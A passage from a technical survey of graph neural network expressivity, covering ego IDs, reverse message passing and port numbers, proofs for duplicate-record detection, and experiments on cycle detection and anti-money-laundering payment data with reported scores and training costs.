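The bounds also apply to a single run in which all nodes compute their outputs at once. A network with ego IDs makes $n$ runs, which together can do more. As shown earlier, by repeating the run for every node, a network with one mark can count the 4-cycles through each node with a fixed number of layers and a few numbers per state, whereas a single run for all nodes needs a depth and width that grow with $n$. For a general pattern, however, the construction with unique IDs still has to store a list of edges in each run that grows with the number of edges around the marked node.

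Loukas tested how size matters by training GINs with shortcut connections between layers to decide whether a graph contains a cycle of length four. The graphs had 8 to 44 nodes with fixed IDs, and exactly half contained such a cycle. Each graph size had 1,000 graphs for training and 200 for testing. Loukas trained 240 networks in all, with 5 to 20 layers and 2 to 20 coordinates per state.

On graphs with up to 16 nodes, even small networks classified every test graph correctly. On larger graphs, no network exceeded 95%, and on the largest the best accuracy was below 80%, although the cycles were no longer than before. Networks with a larger product $dw$ generally did better, and it mattered little whether they were deep or wide. These results agree with the theory but cannot confirm the exact bounds because, as Loukas notes, training may have missed better solutions. They also depended on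 each node keeping the same ID in every graph. When the IDs changed at random from graph to graph, the network did not learn to classify new graphs.

### How long do the IDs get?

The IDs in Egressy and colleagues' construction are much longer than they need to be. Ten bits are enough to tell 1,000 nodes apart, but the construction writes their IDs in base 2,000, where each digit takes 11 bits. A node at distance 10 from the mark has an 11-digit ID, which takes about 121 bits. On a path of 1,000 nodes with the mark at one end, the last node's ID has 1,000 digits and takes about 11,000 bits.

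Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to $2^{53}$, or about $9 \times 10^{15}$. Among 1,000 nodes, the IDs at distance 5 are larger than $2000^5 = 3.2 \times 10^{16}$. At that size, representable numbers are at least 4 apart, so two IDs whose last digits differ by 1 can become equal after rounding. A network can avoid this by storing each digit in a separate coordinate, but its width must then grow with the distance.

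This difficulty arises for long cycles and for properties of the whole graph, but it is not a serious obstacle for small patterns. For example, all nodes of a triangle lie within one step of the marked node, so their IDs have at most two digits.

### IDs that depend on an arbitrary choice

The IDs also depend on the port numbering. Swapping B's two incoming port numbers would change E's ID from 116 to 117, even though the payments stayed the same. Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. In a hexagon with one marked node, a reflection swaps that node's two neighbours, so no equivariant rule can give them different IDs. The algorithm can do so only because the port numbers distinguish them.

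This need not affect the final answer. Whether A belongs to a copy of some pattern depends only on the graph, so a network that answers correctly gives the same answer for every numbering. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) calls a network ID-invariant on a graph if its output stays the same under every assignment of unique IDs. Only the output has to meet this condition. The intermediate states must be able to depend on the IDs, which the network uses to recognise a node it has encountered before.

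But the theorem guarantees only that a network with the correct answers exists, and training may produce a network that relies on the particular IDs. *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) warns that networks tend to overfit IDs. Even in theory, it is unclear what more limited networks can do with IDs if the answer must not depend on them. Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) study this question in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* for several classes of networks that aggregate by maximum or by sum.

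### Which additions does a task need?

Egressy and colleagues showed that the three additions are enough for every pattern, but not which of them a particular pattern requires. Ashwin Ganesan determined this for several tasks, most of them about duplicate records in a database, in *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*. As in the earlier customer example, edges lead from records to attributes such as phone numbers and email addresses. Records, attributes and edges all have types. The network must flag a record if another record of the same type shares at least $r$ attributes with it through edges of the same type. A single shared phone number may only mean that two people live together, so two shared attributes are stronger evidence.

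| Task | Additions that Ganesan proposes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| One shared attribute | reverse message passing | 2 |
| One shared attribute, with parallel edges | reverse message passing, incoming port numbers | 2 |
| Two or more shared attributes | reverse message passing, ego IDs | 4 |
| Two or more shared attributes, with parallel edges | reverse message passing, incoming port numbers, ego IDs | 4 |
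| Directed cycle of length $\ell$ | ego IDs (shown only for certain pairs of graphs) | $\ell$ |

The proposed networks solve the duplicate tasks correctly on every graph of the stated kind, with any port numbering. Reverse message passing and ego IDs preserve equivariance, so three of the five rows involve no arbitrary choice.

### One shared attribute

All edges lead from records to attributes, so without reverse message passing no record receives a message. A record that shares its email address with another record then gets the same state as one whose address is unique. With reverse message passing, two layers are enough. In the first, each attribute counts the records that list it, by record type and edge type. In the second, it sends these counts back to the records, and a record is a possible duplicate if any relevant count is at least two. One layer is too few because the attributes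 would send their messages before counting the records.

The counts can be useful beyond this yes-or-no question. If one agent registers hundreds of companies under the same phone number, sharing that number is very weak evidence that two company records are duplicates. A method that compares two records without using the rest of the graph would miss this.

Parallel edges make these counts unreliable, and incoming port numbers solve the problem, as described in the section on port numbers. Ego IDs would also work. Ganesan's proof that reverse message passing alone fails does not cover them, because it gives all records the same starting state. If a run marks record $u$, each attribute of $u$ can check whether it also receives a message from an unmarked record of the same type. Parallel edges from $u$ do no harm, because all their messages carry the mark. This method also takes two layers,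 but it needs a separate run for each record, so port numbers require less computation here.

### Two shared attributes

Finding a single shared attribute is easy because the network can check at each attribute separately whether a second record lists it. To find two shared attributes, the network has to establish that the same other record lists both. Ganesan proved that reverse message passing and port numbers cannot guarantee this, even in graphs without parallel edges.

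The proof for two attributes uses two databases. Each has four records $u, v, w, x$ of the same type, two phone numbers $p_1, p_2$ and two email addresses $e_1, e_2$.

| Record | Lists in the first database | Lists in the second database |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ | $p_1$, $e_1$ | $p_1$, $e_1$ |
| $v$ | $p_1$, $e_1$ | $p_1$, $e_2$ |
| $w$ | $p_2$, $e_2$ | $p_2$, $e_1$ |
| $x$ | $p_2$, $e_2$ | $p_2$, $e_2$ |

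In the first database, $u$ shares both attributes with $v$. In the second, $u$ shares its phone number with $v$ and its email address with $w$, but no other node shares both. The correct answer for $u$ is therefore 1 in the first database and 0 in the second.

Now suppose each record's outgoing port 1 leads to its phone number and port 2 to its email address. In the first database, each attribute's incoming port 1 connects to $u$ or $w$, and port 2 to $v$ or $x$. In the second, port 1 connects to $u$ or $x$, and port 2 to $v$ or $w$. Every attribute in both databases then has exactly one record at port 1 and one at port 2.

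Suppose that after some layer, each of four groups has a single state that is the same in both databases: the records at port 1, the records at port 2, the phone numbers and the email addresses. At the next layer, every phone number and every email address receives one message from a record at port 1 and one from a record at port 2, with the same port numbers everywhere. Every record receives one message from a phone number and one from an email address, with the same port numbers as all other records in its group. Each group therefore still has a single state, the same in both databases. Since $u$ is at port 1 in both databases, the network gives it the same output in both.

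Ganesan emphasises that this failure occurs even on acyclic graphs. The graphs are acyclic only when edge directions count, because every edge leads from a record to an attribute. Reverse message passing sends messages both ways, and without the directions both databases consist of rings. The first has two rings of length 4, $u, p_1, v, e_1$ and $w, p_2, x, e_2$. The second is a single ring of length 8, in the order $u, p_1, v, e_2, x, p_2, w, e_1$. The proof is a new version of the comparison between two triangles and a hexagon. Ganesan's contribution is to show that this familiar failure affects an ordinary database task.

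Marking $u$ solves the problem in four layers:

| Layer | What the nodes compute | First database | Second database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each attribute records whether $u$ lists it | $p_1$ and $e_1$: yes | $p_1$ and $e_1$: yes |
| 2 | Each other record counts its attributes that $u$ also lists | $v$: 2, $w$: 0, $x$: 0 | $v$: 1, $w$: 1, $x$: 0 |
| 3 | Each attribute of $u$ finds the largest count among the other records that list it | $p_1$: 2, $e_1$: 2 | $p_1$: 1, $e_1$: 1 |
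| 4 | $u$ takes the largest of these numbers | 2 | 1 |

The network flags $u$ if the final number is at least 2, or at least $r$ in the general task. Records of other types do not count. On the ring of length 4, the mark needs four steps to travel round and return to $u$. Three layers are therefore not enough, because the state of $u$ is then still the same in both databases.

It was to be expected that this method would succeed for $r = 2$, because two records that share two attributes form a cycle of length four, and a network with one mark can count such cycles. The construction also works for larger $r$ with the same four layers.

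With parallel edges, Ganesan adds incoming port numbers and justifies this by the theorem about one shared attribute. That theorem excludes ego IDs, so it does not prove that a network with ego IDs needs port numbers, but a small example does. Suppose a database consists of records $u$, $v$ and $w$ and phone numbers $p$ and $q$, and $u$ lists each number once. In one version, $v$ and $w$ also list each number once. In the other, $v$ lists $p$ twice and $w$ lists $q$ twice. If an ego ID marks $u$, each phone number receives one message from a marked record and two from unmarked records in both versions, and each unmarked record has two edges to phone numbers. The network therefore cannot separate the two versions, although $u$ shares two numbers with another record only in the first.

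### Why use a network to find duplicates?

If the data are clean, an ordinary program can find duplicates by grouping the records that list the same attribute and counting how many attributes each pair shares. Ganesan acknowledges this and argues that networks are useful because real data contain errors and variant spellings. Exact matching treats "John Smith" and "John F. Smith" as different names, but a trained network might give them a similarity of 0.92. If the records also share a phone number, their total is 1.92, close to two full matches.

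Ganesan argues that the limits carry over to such similarity scores. Clean data are a special case of noisy data, so a network that cannot give the right answers on all clean databases cannot compute a score that matches those answers on all of them. The argument is valid, but it requires the score to match on every clean database, including the rings of length 4 and 8. A network could fail on those rings and still work well on most real records.

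Ganesan's theorems show that ego IDs are necessary for networks that have only the three additions to choose from. Ganesan notes that the theorems don't cover other methods, such as networks that assign states to pairs of nodes.

### Directed cycles

For directed cycles, Ganesan uses the familiar comparison of two directed rings of length $\ell$ with one directed ring of length $2\ell$. Ego IDs can separate these two graphs in $\ell$ layers, but the other two additions cannot. No port numbering helps on these rings, whereas in the database example some other numberings would let a network separate the two graphs.

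The positive result is much narrower than the ones for duplicates. Ganesan's proof that ego IDs are sufficient covers only these pairs of rings, because the construction detects closed walks, not cycles. If a node lies on a directed triangle, the mark returns after three layers and again after six, so a network that tests for cycles of length six reports one even if the node lies on none. Rejecting every node whose mark returns earlier would prevent this error, but it would also reject nodes that lie on both a triangle and a cycle of length six.

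Ganesan suggests that the simpler network is enough for the graphs most common in financial regulation, where each node supposedly has only one incoming and one outgoing edge. The paper offers no data for this, and an account that pays two others breaks the condition. The false alarm on a triangle can occur even on graphs that satisfy it.

The theorem of Egressy and colleagues shows that all three additions together are sufficient on directed multigraphs in general. Ganesan leaves open whether a network with ego IDs also needs each of the other two. The hub example from the previous section settles part of this. If we replace every undirected edge in it with two opposite arrows and mark the hub, the hub lies on a directed cycle of length five in the graph built from the hexagon but not in the one built from the triangles. Every node has the same incoming and outgoing neighbours, so reverse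 message passing adds nothing and the hub gets the same output in both graphs. The longer versions work in the same way, so ego IDs and reverse message passing are not enough for cycles of length five or more. A network limited to the three additions also needs port numbers for these cycles.

### Checks on a computer and first training runs

Ganesan checked the negative results by running untrained networks on the pairs of graphs from the proofs. The networks had two to six layers and 32 coordinates per state. For each of the four cases, Ganesan drew 100 random settings of the weights, and the distance between the critical node's final states in the two graphs was exactly zero for every setting.

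Ganesan checked the positive results by programming the constructions from the proofs by hand and running them on the same pairs, with two, three and four shared attributes and with cycles of length three, five and seven. All the answers were correct.

These checks make mistakes in the examples or programs less likely, but they add little to the proofs. A proof that covers all weights already implies zero distance for any 100 of them, and the correct answers come from networks that Ganesan designed for the task. In preliminary tests, networks with the sufficient additions but random weights showed no visible separation in the deeper cases. This is consistent with the theorems, which are only about whether suitable weights exist, but it leaves open how easily training can find them.

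The theorems concern the worst case, and the only training results in Ganesan's paper suggest that typical cases are less clear-cut. Ganesan trained networks on random databases of 60 records with some duplicates inserted. Networks without ego IDs partly succeeded at finding records that share several attributes, although the paper gives no scores. Ganesan attributes this to other signs that happened to accompany the duplicates, such as unusual numbers of nearby edges. Egressy and colleagues describe an extreme case of this effect. Inserting a pattern into a graph whose nodes all have the same degree gives the pattern's nodes higher degrees, so a network can find them without recognising the pattern.

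## How much do the additions help trained networks, and what do they cost?

The theorems so far show that certain networks exist, but training may not find them. Egressy and colleagues therefore trained GINs with and without the additions, first on random graphs whose patterns an ordinary program can label, then on payment data. On the random graphs, scores mostly rose where the theory predicts. On the payment data, reverse message passing and port numbers improved scores greatly, but adding ego IDs to those two improved them by almost nothing.

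### Patterns in random graphs

Egressy and colleagues let the patterns arise by chance so that unusual node degrees would not reveal them. Their generator numbers 8,192 nodes in order and draws 24,576 directed edges. Each edge starts at a random node, and the number of its end node is drawn from a normal distribution centered on the start node's number, with a standard deviation of 11.1. Because most edges join nodes with similar numbers, many small cycles appear. They used one graph each for training, validation and testing. The networks had six layers and, for each node, received everything within three steps of it.

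Each network learned to answer eleven yes-or-no questions at once. Some are about counts, such as whether a node has more than three outgoing edges or more than three distinct recipients. Others are about whether it lies on a directed cycle of a given length. The last two are about patterns that money launderers use. In a scatter-gather pattern, one account sends money to another through at least two intermediaries, and the network must find the final recipient. In a biclique, two accounts each pay the same two recipients, whom the network must find.

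The table gives F1 scores in percent for the rarer of the two answers, averaged over five runs. More than half of the nodes lie on a cycle of length four, and still more on cycles of length five and six, so for these lengths the rarer answer is "no". The second column is a baseline, calculated from the share of each answer, for a program that gives the rarer answer for every node.

| Question | Same answer for all | GIN | Ego IDs only | Reverse only | Reverse and ports | All three |
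|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 outgoing edges | 51.7 | 43.6 | 51.5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| More than 3 distinct recipients | 48.8 | 35.9 | 49.2 | 95.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Cycle of length 2 | 32.1 | 34.7 | 98.1 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 99.0 |
| Cycle of length 3 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 98.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 | 98.7 |
| Cycle of length 4 | 64.2 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 97.5 |
| Cycle of length 5 | 48.8 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 91.6 |
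| Cycle of length 6 | 36.2 | 48.6 | 45.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| Scatter-gather | 48.6 | 69.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 97.4 |
| Biclique | 48.3 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

Reverse message passing raises the score for outgoing edges from 43.6% to 99.1%. Ego IDs alone are enough for cycles of length two and three, where every closed walk is a cycle. At length four they reach only 53.1%, which is lower than the score for answering "no" for every node. All three additions together reach 97.5%.

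Adding ego IDs to the other two additions raises scatter-gather from 67.8% to 97.4%, the largest gain among the patterns that no single addition solves. The network has to detect that two intermediaries received money from the same source, which is the same problem as finding two attributes shared with a single other record. Marking the recipient solves it, provided messages can also travel back to the source.

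Egressy and colleagues conclude that the harder patterns need the full combination of reverse message passing, ego IDs and port numbers. Their experiment supports this for ego IDs but not for port numbers, because the paper gives no score for a GIN with only reverse message passing and ego IDs. Port numbers might add little here, since these graphs have few parallel edges. In a further experiment, they merged parallel edges into single edges, each labeled with the number of edges it replaced. Port numbers then no longer helped with any of the counts, and a plain GIN found the nodes with more than three distinct senders almost perfectly.

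Without ego IDs, reverse message passing alone raises the score for cycles of length six from 48.6% to 71.2%, although it cannot follow a cycle. A likely reason is that it lets the network count edges in both directions and so identify nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges, which cannot lie on any cycle. With an average of three incoming and three outgoing edges per node, about 10% of the nodes are of this kind. They make up nearly half of the 22% of nodes that lie on no cycle of length six.

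The additions also improved other architectures. GAT scored 10.3% even on counting incoming edges, because its weights add up to one, but it reached 98.7% with the three additions. DropGIN, which runs a GIN several times with randomly chosen nodes removed, can separate graphs that colour refinement cannot, yet it scored 45.2% on cycles of length six without the additions. With them, it scored 94.9%, more than ten points above the GIN in the table. Egressy and colleagues say such networks score poorly without the additions because they were designed for undirected graphs without parallel edges.

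### More training data, and random IDs

The networks needed a fair amount of data to learn these patterns. Egressy and colleagues trained a GIN with all three additions on only the five hardest questions, using graphs of different sizes.

| Training nodes | Cycle of length 4 | Cycle of length 5 | Cycle of length 6 | Scatter-gather | Biclique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 65.2 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 65.1 | 60.1 |
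| 4,096 | 95.9 | 92.1 | 76.6 | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| 8,192 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| 16,384 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 99.5 |

With 1,024 training nodes, the network learned almost nothing about cycles of length four, scoring about the same as if it had answered "no" everywhere. Concentrating on five questions instead of eleven also helped, raising the score for cycles of length six from 84.2% to 93.7% with 8,192 training nodes.

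With 65,536 training nodes, the same kind of network scored at least 98.7% on every cycle length from two to ten. Longer cycles were not always harder. With 2,048 training nodes, the network scored 75.5% at length six but 93.4% at length ten. Dead ends may again be the reason, because most nodes in these graphs that can lie on a cycle probably lie on one of length ten. The scores for long cycles are therefore weaker evidence that the network follows the cycle.

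In theory, unique node IDs could replace all three additions, since a large enough network with them can compute any function of a connected graph. Egressy and colleagues tested this by giving every node a random unique integer as an extra feature. A plain GIN with these IDs scored 46.7% on cycles of length four and 66.0% on scatter-gather, slightly less than without them. Adding the IDs to a GIN that already had all three additions lowered its score on cycles of length six from 84.2% to 78.2%.

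A network could in principle use the IDs to recognise a marked node or count distinct senders, but the trained networks did not learn to do so. A mark provides the relevant fact directly, in the same form at every node. With random integers, the network would first have to learn to compare arbitrary numbers. Loukas's networks likewise failed to classify new graphs when the IDs changed from graph to graph.

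### Money laundering and phishing

Banks rarely release transaction data, so Egressy and colleagues used simulated payments from an IBM benchmark. The simulator models banks, companies and individuals, and adds laundering in well-known patterns. The small datasets have 5 to 7 million payments and the medium ones over 30 million. Each size comes in two versions, with laundering in roughly 0.1% or 0.05% of payments. The network trains on the earliest 60% of payments and must classify each payment.

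The Ethereum data are real and contain about 3 million accounts and 13 million transactions, collected by following payments outwards from 1,165 accounts that users had reported for phishing. Here the network classifies accounts, and the table gives F1 scores for the illicit class.

| Additions to GIN | Small, higher rate | Small, lower rate | Medium, higher rate | Medium, lower rate | Ethereum |
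|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 7.9 | 42.2 | 3.9 | 26.9 |
| Ego IDs only | 39.7 | 15.0 | 45.3 | 11.2 | 26.0 |
| Port numbers only | 54.9 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 10.5 | 33.0 |
| Reverse passing only | 46.8 | 16.0 | 51.9 | 14.0 | 36.9 |
| Reverse passing and ports | 56.9 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 11.4 | 42.5 |
| All three | 57.2 | 22.1 | 56.2 | 14.6 | 42.9 |

On the small dataset with more laundering, the score rises from 28.7% to 57.2%, and reverse message passing and port numbers account for all but 0.3 points of the gain. Port numbers alone account for most of it. Part of their benefit may come from timing, because ports are numbered in order of first payment, so a high number marks a recent partner. On Ethereum, reverse message passing is the most useful single addition.

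Using ego IDs along with the other two additions raises or lowers the score by at most 3.2 points. In every column, this change is smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs for at least one of the two networks.

Changing the aggregation function can help about as much as all three additions. PNA combines several aggregations, such as the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation. It is still an ordinary MPNN, so colour refinement limits it. Yet without any additions it scored 56.8% on the small dataset with more laundering, almost the same as GIN with all three. The additions raised PNA's score to 64.6%. They also raised its score on the four other datasets, including Ethereum, where it went from 51.5% to 65.3%.

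Methods that don't run a neural network on the graph also did well. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, classified each payment from its own features plus counts of the suspicious patterns around it, computed by an ordinary program. It outscored GIN with all three additions on every laundering dataset, with 63.2% on the first. The counts gave it an advantage because they cover the patterns that the simulator inserts. PNA with the additions and edge updates, which give each payment its own state that changes from layer to layer, beat XGBoost on all four datasets. But on the medium dataset with more laundering, it led by only 0.8 points, less than its standard deviation.

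Egressy and colleagues also tried three established benchmarks of directed graphs without parallel edges. Two of them, Chameleon and Squirrel, are networks of Wikipedia pages. In the third, Arxiv-Year, the task is to predict the year a paper appeared. The table gives accuracy in percent. The base network is GIN, except in the Squirrel column, where it is GCN.

| Network | Squirrel | Chameleon | Arxiv-Year |
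|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 35.9 | 51.3 | 50.2 |
| Reverse passing | 59.8 | 66.4 | 63.3 |
| Reverse passing and ports | 59.3 | 73.5 | 68.1 |
| All three | 58.4 | 73.7 | 68.0 |

Reverse message passing brings the largest gain on all three, port numbers help on two, and ego IDs again make no clear difference.

### Why ego IDs added so little

The laundering-detection networks had only two layers, while those in the random-graph experiment had six. In two layers, a mark can go to a neighbour and come back, but it needs three to go round a triangle and four to check a scatter-gather pattern from its final recipient. Egressy and colleagues caution that ego IDs might help more in a deeper network.

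They also measured recall, the share of illicit payments that the network finds, for each laundering pattern in the small dataset with more laundering. In a gather-scatter pattern, one account collects money from many others and then distributes it.

| Pattern | GIN | Reverse | Reverse and ports | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many senders to one account | 40.7 | 58.5 | 67.5 | 87.8 |
| One account to many recipients | 64.9 | 80.9 | 91.6 | 80.2 |
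| Cycle | 44.4 | 40.4 | 48.5 | 50.5 |
| Scatter-gather | 51.5 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 90.0 |
| Gather-scatter | 47.2 | 68.5 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
| Bipartite | 34.9 | 36.4 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| No pattern | 4.3 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

Ego IDs barely improve recall on cycles, the pattern for which You and colleagues introduced them, as expected if the mark cannot travel all the way around the cycle. Recall rises sharply for payments from many senders to one account and falls for payments from one account to many recipients, which the theory does not predict. In the small dataset with less laundering, ego IDs lower recall for five of the six patterns, including cycles, where it falls from 42.9% to 28.6%. These swings suggest that much of the variation is due to chance.

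The last row shows another limit. The networks find almost none of the illicit payments that belong to no pattern. No method of detecting patterns can help find these payments, however expressive it is, and they lower the score for the whole dataset.

On Ethereum, the useful signals may be closer to the account. Egressy and colleagues plotted some of the clusters around known phishing accounts and judged that the immediate neighbours matter most: how many payments an account makes and receives, how many partners it has, and whether money comes straight back. Reverse message passing and port numbers already provide all of these except the last.

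### Newer results on the same data

Bilgi and Atasu repeated the comparison on six laundering datasets, including two with about 180 million payments each, and added their own MEGA-GNN. All the networks compared update edge states as well as node states. "Multi" marks networks with all three additions. MEGA-PNA has reverse message passing and ego IDs but groups payments by sender instead of using ports. FraudGT is a graph transformer, which uses attention to weight its inputs.

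| Network | Small, higher | Small, lower | Medium, higher | Medium, lower | Large, higher | Large, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA | 63.0 | 21.0 | 66.9 | 31.8 | 55.0 | 20.5 |
| Multi-PNA | 67.4 | 35.4 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 72.4 | 33.5 |
| FraudGT | 69.7 | 28.7 | 63.4 | 24.0 | 54.4 | 11.0 |
| Multi-FraudGT | 75.8 | 45.7 | 76.0 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 35.5 |
| MEGA-PNA | 74.0 | 46.3 | 78.3 | 49.4 | 77.0 | 38.3 |

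The three additions help both PNA and the transformer on every dataset, often by more than ten points. Grouping by sender improves scores further. MEGA-PNA had the highest score on five of the six datasets, and across three base architectures the MEGA version beat the version with port numbers in 17 of 18 comparisons. On Ethereum, the two PNA versions were nearly equal, at 64.8% and 64.6%.

These scores are comparable only within one paper. On the medium dataset with more laundering, Egressy and colleagues measured a score of 66.5% for PNA with all three additions and edge updates, while Bilgi and Atasu measured 76.1%. That difference is as large as the gain from the additions in the table above.

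Two controls support the claim that grouping matters because it keeps each sender's payments together. In the first, Bilgi and Atasu assigned payments to senders at random but kept the group sizes the same. MEGA-PNA's score fell from 74.0% to 66.9% on the first dataset, and MEGA-GIN's fell from 46.1% to 9.7% on the medium dataset with less laundering. In the second, they merged repeated payments on Ethereum. Grouping put PNA 5.2 points ahead of the plain version before any merging, but the lead disappeared once all repeated payments were merged.

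A small artificial task shows why port numbers may do less well. The network had to compute quantities such as the largest total that any one sender had paid. Port numbers in principle provide the necessary information, since all payments from one sender share a number. They reduced PNA's average error only from 0.256 to 0.198, while grouping reduced it to 0.101. As with random IDs, the network learns to use only part of the information available.

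Bilgi and Atasu also added the components of MEGA-GNN one at a time to GIN and PNA, on four laundering datasets and Ethereum. Adding reverse message passing to networks that already grouped payments by sender changed the laundering scores by −0.7 to +4.9 points and raised the Ethereum scores by 13.9 points for GIN and 5.7 for PNA. Adding ego IDs next raised the score in five of the ten cases and lowered it in the rest. The score rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points in all four cases with the lower laundering rate, and fell in both Ethereum cases. These networks also had two layers, so the results don't show whether a deeper network would benefit more.

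The additions also help outside finance. Bilgi and Atasu tested networks on predicting whether Reddit or Wikipedia users were about to be banned, and whether students were about to drop out of an online course. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The three additions raised GIN's score from 56.9% to 65.5% on Reddit, from 82.0% to 90.3% on Wikipedia and from 66.2% to 73.7% on the course data. They also helped PNA on Wikipedia and the course data, but not on Reddit.

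Work from 2026 still uses these methods, though not always all three. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) combines reverse message passing, port numbers and edge updates. Its best F1 score on the small dataset with more laundering is 68.4%, in the same range as Multi-PNA, which also has ego IDs. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) still treats Multi-PNA as state of the art on both the artificial patterns and the laundering data, although MEGA-PNA and Multi-FraudGT have outscored it on the laundering data.

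### Training time and memory

Egressy and colleagues timed a two-layer GIN on the small dataset with more laundering, using a single graphics processor.

| Network | Training time (seconds) | Payments classified per second |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 1,876 | 53,130 |
| Port numbers only | 2,007 | 58,663 |
| Ego IDs only | 1,873 | 58,533 |
| Reverse passing only | 12,510 | 21,067 |
| Reverse passing and ports | 13,051 | 18,763 |
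| All three | 12,958 | 18,700 |

Reverse message passing makes training almost seven times as long. Each layer sends two messages per edge instead of one, which by itself should about double the time. It also doubles the memory the network needs, so the processor can handle fewer payments at a time. Even so, a trained network with all three additions could classify all 5 million payments in the dataset in about four and a half minutes.

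Port numbers require sorting the edges once before training and add two numbers to each edge's features. The networks with only port numbers or only ego IDs classified payments about 10% faster than the plain GIN. Neither addition removes any work, so the timings seem to be imprecise by roughly that much.

Bilgi and Atasu found a smaller but still large slowdown on a newer processor. Adding all three to GIN raised the training time per epoch from 2.2 to 8.7 seconds and peak memory from 0.5 to 2.2 gigabytes. The transformer with the additions took 92 seconds per epoch.

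Their measurements also show how each component affects speed and accuracy. On the small dataset with more laundering, plain PNA classified about 278,000 payments per second and scored 63.0%. Grouping by sender reduced the speed to 237,000 and raised the score to 73.7%. Adding reverse message passing then cut the speed to 56,000 and raised the score by another 1.3 points. On Ethereum, the same step more than halved the speed but raised the score by 5.7 points, so whether reverse message passing is worth the slowdown depends on the data.

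Decision trees train much faster. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) reports training times of about 5 minutes for XGBoost on an ordinary processor, and about 2 hours for GIN and 3 hours for PNA on a graphics processor. That XGBoost model used only a table of payments. The version that was competitive with the networks above also needed pattern counts, which take extra time to compute.

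### Are ego IDs free?

Egressy and colleagues measured no computational overhead from ego IDs, but Ganesan, in *A Tight Expressivity Hierarchy for GNN-Based Entity Resolution in Master Data Management*, calculates that they increase the computation per layer from $O(|E|)$ to $O(|V| \cdot |E|)$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $|E|$ the number of edges. The two results are for different ways of running the network.

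Ganesan considers a network that processes the whole graph at once. Without ego IDs, a single pass sends one message along each edge per layer and produces the outputs for all nodes. With ego IDs, classifying all nodes takes $|V|$ passes, each with a different node marked. The small dataset with more laundering has 515,088 accounts and 5,078,345 payments, so a full pass for every account would send about 2.6 trillion messages per layer instead of 5 million.

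On the payment data, Egressy and colleagues sample up to 100 neighbours of each target, then up to 100 neighbours of each of those, and run the network on the sample instead of running full passes. The network therefore already does separate work for each target and forgoes the computation that a shared pass would save. The mark adds almost no further computation, because it is only one more number in each node's features. If every account had the largest possible sample of 10,100 neighbours, the samples would contain about 5 billion neighbours, roughly a thousand times the number of messages in one layer of a full pass.

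Sampling is common on graphs of this size for reasons unrelated to ego IDs. *Privacy-Preserving GNN Inference on Financial Transaction Graphs via Homomorphic Encryption* (Bilgi, Mutluergil and colleagues, 2026) describes processing a full graph with millions of edges as intractable. Its network classifies encrypted payments from several banks and aggregates incoming and outgoing payments separately. The network samples a new neighbourhood for each payment a bank asks about, so each query already requires its own run.

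The mark adds computation unless the program already processes each target's neighbourhood separately. A program can save work by merging the overlapping neighbourhoods of several targets into one graph, but several nodes would then carry the same mark, and a message from another marked node could be mistaken for the target's own mark coming back. Keeping the neighbourhoods separate prevents this but loses the saving.

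Ganesan calls the factor of $|V|$ in computation unavoidable for finding records that share two or more attributes. The theorem shows that a network limited to the three additions needs ego IDs for this task, but not that every run has to cover the whole graph. Four layers are enough, and in four layers only nodes within four steps can affect the marked record. If few records share each attribute, these neighbourhoods are small and the total computation is far below $|V| \cdot |E|$. It comes much closer to that figure when thousands of companies list the same agent's phone number, because each company's neighbourhood then contains all the others. Sampling would reduce the computation, but it might leave out the one record that shares a second attribute.

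## What other ways past the bound exist, and does passing it improve predictions?

Researchers have proposed many additions besides reverse message passing, port numbers and ego IDs. Most either give states to groups of nodes or compute extra node features before the network runs. The table compares their computational requirements on a graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $T$ triangles.

| Method | Memory | Time |
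|---|---|---|
| States for $k$-tuples of nodes | $n^k$ states | about $n^{k+1}$ steps per layer |
| States for pairs of edges | $m^2$ states | about $m^3$ steps per layer |
| Edges between a node's neighbours | up to $n + \min(m, 3T)$ states | $2m + 3T$ messages per layer |
| Counts of a pattern with $p$ nodes | a few numbers per node | up to about $n^p$ checks, once |
| Positional features | a few numbers per node | distances between all pairs of nodes, once |
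| Random features | a few numbers per node | almost none |

These methods let networks separate many graphs that colour refinement cannot. But colour refinement already separates nearly all the graphs in common benchmarks, and being able to separate more graphs can make predictions on new graphs better or worse.

### Networks on tuples of nodes

A network can match 2-WL by storing a state for every ordered pair of nodes, as PPGN (Maron et al., 2019) does. PPGN can therefore separate decalin from bicyclopentyl, but not the rook's graph from the Shrikhande graph. A molecule with 30 atoms has 900 pairs, but the small laundering dataset, with 515,088 accounts, has about 265 billion, and storing one four-byte number for each would take about a terabyte.

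Two numbering conventions exist for these tests. The numbers here follow the "folklore" convention, which recolours a pair $(u,v)$ by looking at $(u,w)$ and $(w,v)$ together for each node $w$:

$$\{\!\!\{\big(c(u,w),\ c(w,v)\big) : w \in V\}\!\!\}.$$

Many papers on graph learning instead use the "oblivious" convention, which collects the two kinds of pair separately:

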